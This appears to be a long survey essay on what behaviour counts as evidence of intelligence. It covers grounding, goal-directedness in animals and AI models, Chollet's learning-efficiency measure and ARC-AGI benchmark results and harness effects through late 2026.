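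The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI is a form of agency without intelligence. He accepts that AI systems act, in the sense that they interact with their surroundings, operate with some independence and adapt. In his view, engineers have separated success at a task from any need for intelligence. One of his examples is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which much simpler movements than a person's get the plates clean, so they didn't need a robot that could stand at a sink and wash up as people do. This explains a dishwasher's success well, but it is harder to apply to a system that copes with surroundings nobody arranged for it.

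Chen and colleagues think that intelligence can exist without much agency. They accept that the language models of early 2026 did not form independent goals and typically acted only when a user gave them a task, but they reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy" (quoted in Daily Nous). They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They say autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate issue.

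Will Conner, a commenter on the post, finds this much too quick. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between subjects, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. Saying that an oracle would be intelligent doesn't refute that view. Conner also points out that some of Chen and colleagues' other examples are convincing cases of intelligence but not obviously of general intelligence, which is what Chen and colleagues set out to show.

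Conner is right that the oracle example needs an argument, and a human case supplies one. Suppose an illness takes away a mathematician's initiative, so that she sits in silence until somebody asks her a question, then answers as well as she ever did. We would say that she had lost her drive but not her intelligence. In Block's terms, she still has the capacity.

But she can't answer a hard question without forming some goals. To find a proof, she may decide to try a simpler case first, then give that up and look for a counterexample. Conner's requirement is convincing if it concerns intermediate goals like these, since an oracle that couldn't form them would answer hard questions poorly. It is less convincing if the system must also choose its ultimate aims, since people did not choose to want food or company. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*,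 also count motivation as part of intelligence but say that an uncaring algorithm that "only does as instructed" could be intelligent. Behaviour can provide evidence of intermediate goals, but seeing a system reach an outcome is not enough to show that the outcome was its goal.

### Words and the things they refer to

Sara Talpos interviewed the linguist Emily Bender and four other researchers for the magazine *Undark* in September 2026. *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the interviews, reports Bender's view that language models find patterns in text and learn to build convincing sentences, but skill with words doesn't prove a grasp of their meaning. People who read coherent text automatically assume that somebody's thoughts lie behind it, and they supply the meaning from their own knowledge and experience. Searle had similarly said that any meaning in a computer's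 symbols is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the problem in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks as a defence. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

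Unlike the Chinese Room, the octopus story predicts an observable failure. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Talpos also interviewed, gives a more ordinary example in which ChatGPT tells someone to fix a dishwasher by pressing the red button to the left of the door, but there are two red buttons. A person would look at the machine and probably work out which one to press. Mitchell doubts that a system that can write the instructions could necessarily apply them in an unfamiliar setting. Researchers could test this by showing a system such a dishwasher through a camera.

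Success at such a test would not satisfy everyone. Bender could point out that a model may give good advice about bears because people have written so much about them. But the octopus example weakens the case for making grounding a requirement for intelligence. Bender and Koller describe the octopus as extremely intelligent from the start. It doesn't know what English words mean, but neither would a brilliant person who knew no English. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, a commentary on the interviews, Downes (2026) adds that the interviewed experts don't explain how people attach meaning to words, and suspects that they don't know.

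Ma and Narayanan defend the requirement by defining grounding more exactly. A system's symbols are grounded if it gives them consistent, causal values that depend on things outside the symbols themselves. They count a system as intelligent if it has four properties, and they argue that three of them need grounding:

- Motivation needs it because a system must be able to tell better states of its environment from worse ones.
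- Understanding of causes needs it because a system has to act and see what changes.
- Learning from experience needs it because a system has to know whether it is improving.
- Prediction does not need it. They take language models' success in the Turing test as proof, though this assumes that the models' words are not already grounded.

None of this requires a body. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that uses the internet and must earn a set amount of money. It could sell code fixes, compare what different jobs pay and change its plans. On their definition, an AI agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the fault already has some grounding. Someone could test for this grounding by changing the environment and seeing whether the agent's use of symbols changed to match.

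Ma and Narayanan say that this kind of interaction solves the Chinese Room problem. Searle had already rejected a similar suggestion. He imagined himself inside a room that controlled a robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he received came from a camera and some of those he handed back moved the robot's legs. He would know neither fact and would still just be matching symbols. Interaction therefore provides grounding as Ma and Narayanan define it, but not the grasp of meaning that Searle asked for.

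Chen and colleagues reply to critics who think intelligence needs a body with the examples of an alien who communicates by radio, a brain in a vat and Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world mostly through text and synthesised speech. Conner objects that Hawking had a body and many aims of his own, and that many critics think feedback from the environment is what matters. The alien presumably learned about its own world too. A fairer test would be a brain that had never received any input except text, but it is hard to have a confident intuition about such a brain.

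Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have used a similar worry to argue that language models don't think. They say that if a model had beliefs, its evidence would consist of beliefs about patterns of words. Such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world, so the model's inferences would nearly always be bad and it would be irrational. But they also hold that anything that thinks is largely rational. In their view, if something never responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to deny that it was a thinker.

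Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is thinking. A maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's work doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. This is true, but the teacher already knows that the pupil can think. If a system got every inference wrong, we would need a reason to call them inferences at all.

Their other suggestion is that language models, if they think at all, probably do so only by association, as when the word "salt" makes you think of pepper. Such a system would be neither rational nor irrational, and would have only the first part of what Block calls "thought or reason". Gottlieb and colleagues propose to tell association from inference by looking at what can change each. Somebody who fears dogs because one bit them may stay afraid after hearing a good argument that a particular dog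 is harmless, and lose the fear only after many pleasant walks with it. A belief that they had inferred should respond to the argument. One could test a language model in a similar way by raising both sound and unsound objections to its conclusions, in an equally confident tone. If it gave way to both equally often, it would probably be responding to the tone.

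## When reaching a goal shows that a system has one

A ball dropped into a bowl always ends up at the bottom, but nobody thinks it was trying to get there. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), explained what is missing in such cases by comparing iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both go straight to their target if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings will press against the card for ever, whereas Romeo will climb a wall or find a way round it. With Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

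James treated choosing the means to a future end as the mark of mind. The evidence for such a choice is what a system does when its usual path is blocked. A useful result isn't enough, since digestion and plant growth also have useful results.

James also described an experiment that shows how little it can take to pass this test. If someone puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot has been amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes concluded that the movement had a purpose. They argued that a mere mechanism wouldn't switch feet, just as pulling the trigger for a shotgun's empty barrel doesn't fire the other barrel. James reported their argument without endorsing it. The spinal cord might instead contain several wiping reflexes, with continued irritation setting off another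 when one fails.

A similar doubt applies to James's example of an intact frog trapped under an upturned jar of water. The frog explores until it finds the rim and escapes, whereas air bubbles stay where they are. But an animal that thrashed about at random until it could breathe would also get out eventually. A detour is better evidence of a goal if the animal takes it directly, because then something about where the path leads must be guiding its choice.

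### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* is famous for behaviour that seems to have a goal until someone interferes with it. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and leaves it there while she goes inside. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who popularised the story in 1963, wrote that this once happened 40 times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour, and Dennett used the story in his writing for 30 years.

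In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the 40 repetitions in 1879. In another colony of the same species, Fabre found that the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few trials. Wooldridge's likely source, a 1931 book, followed Fabre's result with a contrary one from an American wasp, which Wooldridge left out. Jane Brockmann later tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to as many as 15 places around the burrow. Twelve repeated the burrow visit every time, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

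Some of the repetition may also have a practical explanation. As Keijzer reports, Walter Teschner noticed in 1959 that some digger wasps go inside the burrow to turn round, which puts them in position to pull the prey in. To skip the visit, they would have to learn to turn outside. One wasp on a steep slope kept losing her caterpillar while she turned. On the seventh attempt she held it in place with her legs and got it in.

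These results undermine the story as proof that insects are automata, but they don't show that every wasp was pursuing the goal of feeding her young. Even the twelve stubborn wasps brought the prey back to the entrance from every direction, and were rigid only about what they did next. An observer therefore has to say which result an animal is supposed to be aiming for. A wasp could be aiming to get the cricket to the entrance without aiming to get it inside.

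The ethologist Gerard Baerends found better evidence about feeding in a related species. The wasp visits her nest without a caterpillar, then brings more or fewer caterpillars depending on what she found. When Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests, the wasps adjusted their deliveries. A fixed routine of bringing three caterpillars would not have produced that pattern. The deliveries depended on how much food the larva still needed, or at least on some sign of it.

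### Making the result worthless

An experimenter can also make a result less attractive, rather than block the path to it, and see whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

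The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters can do this by making an animal feel sick after eating the food. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but no food came. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

If the original training had only taught the rats a habit of pressing whenever they saw the lever, that habit should have been equally strong in both groups, because both had earned the same food in the same way. A new dislike of the food would have affected a rat's pressing only after it pressed, received the food and found it unpleasant. This could not happen during the test, because no food came. The rats' pressing must therefore have depended on what they had learned about the food that pressing used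 to bring.

The control rats also had an aversion, so the result can't be explained just by illness making the rats less active. Later tests, in which pressing again produced the foods, confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Because the foods alternated within a session, it is also unlikely that the surroundings merely reminded one group more strongly of its disliked food.

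Before anyone made the food unpleasant, a rat with a goal and a rat with only a habit could both have pressed quickly and eaten well, so an observer could not have told them apart by their success at pressing. According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, an animal that adjusts to the change must know that the action produces the outcome and be able to judge that outcome by what it wants now. If it meets both conditions, there is good reason to call the behaviour goal-directed.

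### When an action turns into a habit

The same rat can lose this flexibility. De Wit and colleagues recount that after moderate training, rats work less for a food they no longer want, but after long training they keep pressing for it. Psychologists then call the behaviour a habit. The rat is as competent as before and its pressing looks the same, but how much it presses no longer depends on whether it currently wants the food.

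Dickinson argued that long training might produce a habit because a rat that presses steadily stops experiencing the connection between pressing more and getting more food, rather than because of the amount of practice itself. When he arranged a weak connection from the start, even limited training tended to produce a habit. He concluded that the same activity could be an action or a habit, depending on the training.

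Researchers have found it hard to produce this change in people. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016. In one experiment, students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Someone with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal that had prevented shocks to that wrist, but the longer training didn't make students more likely to do so.

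In another experiment, people pressed keys to earn popcorn and M&Ms for one day or three. The one-day group made about 2,100 presses on average and the three-day group about 11,400. After eating as much as they wanted of one snack, both groups cut their pressing for it by similar amounts. The researchers also failed to reproduce the only earlier study in which longer training had made people cut back less after eating their fill.

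These failures don't show that people have no habits. Participants in all five experiments sometimes pressed for the unwanted outcomes, but more training did not make them do so more often. People may form habits during training and then override them when paying attention to a simple task. Keeping two actions available may also help people remember what each one is for, since de Wit and colleagues note that rats given a choice during training stay goal-directed even after long practice.

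In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) had more success with a game on people's own phones. Participants could open it at any time to look for gold worth real money, and each visit cost them a little gold. On the third or tenth day, the game told them that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless. In the statistical model, visits fell by about 88 per cent from the day before among people with short training, and by 72 to 77 per cent in the two groups with longer training. But a measure of how well each person adapted showed no difference between short and long training, so the evidence for a general effect is mixed.

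Researchers can also test for habits by making an action prevent the reward it used to produce. A rat or a person pressing to get the reward should then stop. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test did not reveal the expected habits in people either.

### Flatworms that grow barium-proof heads

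The biologist Michael Levin applies James's idea to cells and tissues. He describes intelligence as an ability to reach the same goal by different means, and thinks it comes in degrees. For Levin, a goal is roughly a state that a system works to reach and returns to when disturbed. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) describe his approach as mapping what different systems can do instead of trying to separate things with minds from things without them.

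One of Levin's favourite examples is a 2019 experiment by Maya Emmons-Bell, Levin and colleagues on the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow a lost head. The researchers put worms in barium chloride solution, and the worms' heads soon disintegrated. Barium blocks the channels that let potassium out of cells, which disturbs the electrical activity of nerve and muscle cells. But worms kept in fresh barium solution grew new heads that tolerated it.

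The team compared gene activity in the new heads with that in ordinary ones and found changes that suggested how the new heads might cope with over-excited cells. To test this, they blocked chloride or calcium channels, and the original heads adapted to the barium without falling off first. When they blocked another family of channels, called TRPM, the adapted heads lost their tolerance. Levin emphasises that flatworms would not normally meet barium, so evolution is unlikely to have given them a specific response to it. He describes the tissue as having a fixed goal, a working head, and finding an unusual way to reach it.

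Feedback control is a less striking explanation. Cells could detect that they are over-excited and change the activity of certain genes until the excitation falls, much as a thermostat turns on the heating regardless of why the room is cold. Flatworms may never have encountered barium, but other causes could easily have over-excited their cells. The experiment doesn't show that the tissue compared different solutions or anticipated what each would do.

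Levin can accept all of this, because he counts feedback control as a simple kind of goal-seeking. He can also point to evidence that the target is a real part of how the worm works. In other experiments, his laboratory briefly disrupted electrical communication between a cut worm's cells, and some worms grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these worms in plain water, the pieces grew two heads again, although nobody had changed their genes. The treatment had apparently changed the body shape that regeneration restores, as turning a dial changes a thermostat's setting.

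That makes it reasonable to say that the tissue has a goal, in the sense of an operative target. It settles whether the tissue is intelligent only if we have already accepted Levin's definition. That definition is useful for finding similar forms of control in very different systems, but it also makes a thermostat slightly intelligent if turning the heating on and off counts as using different means. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean thought or reason needs further evidence.

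### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It calls a system a device if the best description says how it responds to each input, and an agent if the best description says what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees". AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves in the board game Go, only reacts to the current board. But describing its reactions would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is a short description.

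To compare the two descriptions, Orseau and colleagues used Bayes' rule. They began with even odds, so the probability that a system is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the average probability that the device hypotheses gave to it. A set of hypotheses that could fit almost anything has to spread its probability thinly, so it does worse than a set that predicted what actually happened.

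They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and usually took a best step towards it. The calculated odds were roughly as follows.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
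|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | Agent | More than 100 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random | Device | 12 to 1 |

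The inefficient route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. It led to a balloon that was hard to reach, and it had more steps at which the agent hypotheses could predict better than the device hypotheses. A system can therefore have a goal and pursue it badly. The switch from one balloon to another counted as agency only because the researchers allowed for occasional changes of goal; otherwise, the device description was favoured.

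The odds depend on which hypotheses are compared. A triangle that turns at walls might have the goal of avoiding them, but that was not among the four possible goals. The random triangle counted as a probable device only because that was the better of two poor descriptions. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective in this way, because it depends on the observer's knowledge and starting assumptions.

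This method differs from the experiment with the rats in a more important way. A good prediction shows that describing a system by a goal is useful, but an observer who only watches may not discover what would happen if the goal changed. A toy car on a hidden track might go straight to the magenta balloon, but if someone moved the balloon, the car would still go to the balloon's old position. The calculation could include that result, but only after someone had moved the balloon.

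### Measuring goals in language models

People can give a language model a goal by writing an instruction, so researchers often ask how well it pursues that goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers still disagree about what counts as an AI agent. Their survey treats goal-directed behaviour as one of five measurable features of agents, and defines it as forming, understanding and achieving objectives. It includes a common score for navigation tasks, which is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the agent took, or zero if the agent fails. An agent that reaches the goal by a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. This measures how efficiently an agent succeeds, but an agent replaying a memorised route could get full marks.

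Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a model's effort from its ability. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}},$$

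with each result averaged over many attempts. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 per cent. The researchers also tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They used those errors to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured just as carefully in the larger task. If towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17 and the model's actual towers average 16, the model's score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

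Other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers despite random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took too few measurements to know which blocks were tallest, although they could estimate heights reasonably well when that was their only task. Encouraging instructions helped only somewhat.

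The models may have lacked coordination rather than effort, though lack of effort is the more obvious explanation. A person who can chop vegetables and watch a pan may still burn the sauce when doing both, and we would blame either one as readily. Everitt and colleagues report that their measure does not just reflect a decline over longer texts, but they still have to assume that a model able to do each part separately could also combine them if it made full use of its abilities.

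Calculating the score also requires assuming a goal. A working thermostat makes full use of its one ability, so it could score 1, while an intelligent but bored student might score 0.3. The measure is better for comparing how fully systems pursue a given task than for finding out whether they have goals.

Persistence is similarly ambiguous, since Fabre's wasp was persistent too. Everitt and colleagues also had models build a 15-block tower that fell down partway through, and recorded whether the models tried again. In the measuring task, they counted how many measurements a model took before stopping. They point out that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count might reflect a loop instead of determination.

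A test like the one with the rats would tell us more about individual steps. Suppose an AI agent is collecting prices for a report and finds a complete, reliable list halfway through. If it was collecting prices in order to write the report, it should stop looking them up and start writing. If it keeps going through the remaining websites, the original instruction may be controlling its steps regardless of their purpose. The tester should not tell it to stop, because obeying would show only that it follows instructions.

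### Goals without much intelligence

These experiments suggest that a claim that a system has a goal is convincing when its behaviour changes in the right direction after someone moves the target, blocks the usual route, makes the result worthless or breaks the connection between action and result. The change should come before the system could have learned the new behaviour through reward. A single failure to adjust proves less, because the animal may be relying on habit or may not have noticed what changed.

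But a system can pass some of these tests even if its internal workings are very simple. The thermostat responds when someone changes its target, and a headless frog can switch feet. Coelho Mollo therefore has good reason to treat goal-directed behaviour as only one of his four features of intelligence. A single performance without a goal also doesn't show that a system is unintelligent. A pianist, for example, may play a familiar passage from habit while thinking about the next one.

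In the test, the rats acted on two facts they had learned separately, which the thermostat cannot do. They had learned that pressing the lever produced a food and that the food was unpleasant, but pressing had never made them ill. Combining these facts is at least a small step towards reasoning, because neither alone gave them a reason to press less. It need not have involved much thought, though. The lever could have reminded them of the food, and the food of feeling sick, and those associations might have been enough to put them off.

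## Whether learning shows more than skill does

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess with skill that its engineers had given it, whereas Kasparov had learned his, starting as a child. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this difference matters more than how well either played. In their view, a system shows intelligence by acquiring a skill, and the finished skill may be little evidence of it.

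The philosopher Ellen Fridland defends a version of this view in *Learning Our Way to Intelligence* (2015). Coelho Mollo found four features in most definitions of intelligence, and reports that Fridland singles out one of them, adaptivity, or learning from experience, and thinks it explains the other three. Learning might explain flexibility and generality as follows. An animal that changes its behaviour after a failure has a way to cope when its surroundings change, and if it can learn about many kinds of thing, it will come to behave appropriately in many situations.

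Goals are harder to explain through learning. An animal can learn from failure only if something already counts as failure for it, so it seems to need a goal before it can learn. Coelho Mollo doesn't think any of the four features is more central than the others, but he calls goal-directedness the most primitive. Deep Blue is also a problem for Fridland's view, because it adjusted to its opponent's replies without learning anything. Someone who shares her view could answer that the flexibility came from the engineers, who had learned a great deal about chess.

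### How to buy a skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, also emphasises the engineers' role. He explains why we rightly take a strong human chess player to be intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using abilities that would also have let them learn many other things. We can't assume this about a machine, which may have acquired the same skill in another way.

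Chollet says that experimenters can "buy" a system as much skill as they like, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. Deep Blue's engineers built in knowledge through its formula for scoring positions. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 relied on training data, playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years against itself before it beat the world champions in 2019. It then won more than 99 per cent of its games against the public, but a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly. Block's lookup table is the extreme case of "bought" skill, because its programmers supplied every reply in advance.

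Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. He uses this to answer the complaint, which Gilestro also makes, that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. He thinks people who make this complaint confuse a process with its product. Researchers used intelligence to write a chess program, but the program need not have any.

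This describes Deep Blue well, but it is less accurate for AlphaZero, a later chess program from DeepMind. AlphaZero started with only the rules and taught itself to play, so its skill didn't come entirely from its engineers. But it needed about 44 million practice games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. It did learn, but very inefficiently, which is why Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns.

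Chollet's conclusion also does not account for tasks that are too open-ended for training to cover. Training can cover a fixed game fairly thoroughly, but Shieber's calculation shows that no machine could store replies for a long, unrestricted conversation. Success at such a task is therefore evidence that a system can handle cases it has not met before. Chollet could accept this and add that a test should then measure how far beyond familiar cases the system can go.

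### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, Chollet's measure of intelligence is the average, over some range of tasks, of

$$\frac{\text{skill gained} \times \text{difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

The terms have special meanings:

- Skill gained is how much better the system does the task after learning.
- Difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the training examples. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the examples already solves the whole task.
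- Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system contained at the start, whether it came from engineers, evolution or earlier training.
- Experience is how much relevant new information the system received while learning. Repeats of what it already knew don't count.

The full version defines difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it cannot be calculated exactly. It also averages over different ways of teaching each task and lets the experimenter give some tasks more weight.

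Suppose two systems learn to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones in photographs. System A learns from ten labelled photographs and system B from a million. Both then get 90 per cent of new photographs right. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so each has gained 40 percentage points. For simplicity, the difficulty is 1 for both, and each labelled photograph counts as one unit of experience.

| | Prior knowledge | Experience | Points gained per million units |
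|---|---|---|---|
| System A, starting from nothing | 0 | 10 | 4,000,000 |
| System B, starting from nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 | 40 |
| System A, with a built-in guide to mushrooms | 4,000,000 | 10 | about 10 |

If both systems started from nothing, A learned 100,000 times as efficiently as B, since A needed ten examples and B needed a million. But if A's designers had built in a guide to mushrooms equivalent to four million photographs, B was four times as efficient as A. An observer who watched both systems learn but didn't know about the guide would rank them the wrong way round.

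Someone who only wants mushrooms sorted has no reason to prefer either system. The measure matters to someone who may later need the system they choose to learn about berries. If A started from nothing, it will probably learn quickly again, but there is no reason to expect that if it relied on the guide to mushrooms.

To say that intelligence is nothing but this efficiency is a stronger claim. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in dialogue form, welcomes Chollet's definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. The more cautious claim is that efficient learning is one kind of evidence of intelligence, so a system that learns slowly could still show its intelligence in some other way.

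### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet couldn't calculate his measure, so he designed a test meant to control for prior knowledge and experience. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid in each pair has green outlines on a black background. In the second grid, every area that an outline completely encloses has turned yellow.

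Every puzzle has a different rule, so a solver can't reuse an old answer. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another, and involve no language or general knowledge. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the second version of the test has the same format, but its puzzles need more steps, such as applying several rules in order or working out what a symbol stands for.

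The third version consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things. For each level, the score depends on how many actions the system took compared with a person:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{person's actions}}{\text{system's actions}}\right)^2.$$

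A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Blind trial and error therefore scores close to zero. Later levels count for more, and a system gets only a little extra credit for beating the person.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | one-step grid puzzles | grid puzzles with several steps | games without instructions |
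| Time a person takes | about 30 seconds | about 5 minutes | about 7 minutes |
| Early AI score | about 20% (2020) | 24% (2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| GPT-6.2 in November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, but a typical person might not. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished every level. The comparison figure for a level is roughly the median result among the people who completed it. This leaves out those who got stuck, so the standard is somewhat higher than the average player's performance.

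### Scores and costs in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 joins OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at the top of ARC Prize's results list, with 93.8 per cent on the second version and 97.72 per cent on the third. But scores on the third version depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores from the standard harness.

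| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives costs for the model just before GPT-6.2. Astra scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent for about $19,000 with the adapter. The better run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while the people who tested the games earned around $20 a game.

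Smaller systems are much cheaper. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winning entry in that year's competition scored its 24 per cent on the second version for 20 cents a puzzle. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, which also had to run offline, scored 91.25 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost-efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet's measure, however, is based on information rather than cost, so a system that learns from very little data could score well on it even if it used a lot of electricity.

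### What a high score shows

Luck and memorised answers can't explain a score near 100 per cent on the third version. The games in the main test are private, and the foundation required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize says that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning. So the model learned unfamiliar games quickly, which is the kind of behaviour that Chollet had said skill alone could not show.

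The harness makes some of the weaker scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing long histories for an earlier model, GPT-5.6. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum effort. If a person did badly at a game because they forgot their reasoning after every move, we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't learn it. In Block's terms, scores from the standard harness may show what a model is disposed to do with a poor memory and underestimate its capacity.

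Other harnesses provide part of the solution. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes one that researchers at Duke University developed using three public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 without it and 97.1 per cent with it on a variant of a fourth public game, but scored 0 either way on a fifth. Some of the intelligence behind the 97.1 per cent presumably belonged to the researchers, who had built in a strategy that suited the fourth game but not the fifth.

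Developers can also increase a model's skill at puzzles by training it on millions of similar ones. The foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly stated that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the model had received the puzzles as grids of numbers and nobody had told it which colours they stood for. The foundation therefore made the private games of the third version unlike the public ones. It also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. These measures make preparation harder, but developers could still have trained their models on many kinds of invented games.

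Melanie Mitchell doubts that a correct answer shows that a model has grasped the intended idea. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger and colleagues, 2025), she and her colleagues gave models simpler puzzles in the ARC format, each built around a concept such as "inside" or "above", and asked for the rule as well as the answer. The best models' rules often relied on superficial features and captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's rules did. For example, a rule might depend on which colour has the highest code number, which would never occur to someone looking at the colours. When the models saw pictures instead of numbers, they gave far fewer correct answers, but many of their rules still captured the right idea. The score alone could therefore overstate or understate a model's ability to abstract.

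An unintended rule that works on every new example may be a sensible one that the puzzle's author overlooked. But if a rule works only because of some accident in the grids, changing them will expose it. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a solver can reuse the rule it inferred in closely related cases. The third version of ARC also tests reuse, since later levels of a game combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

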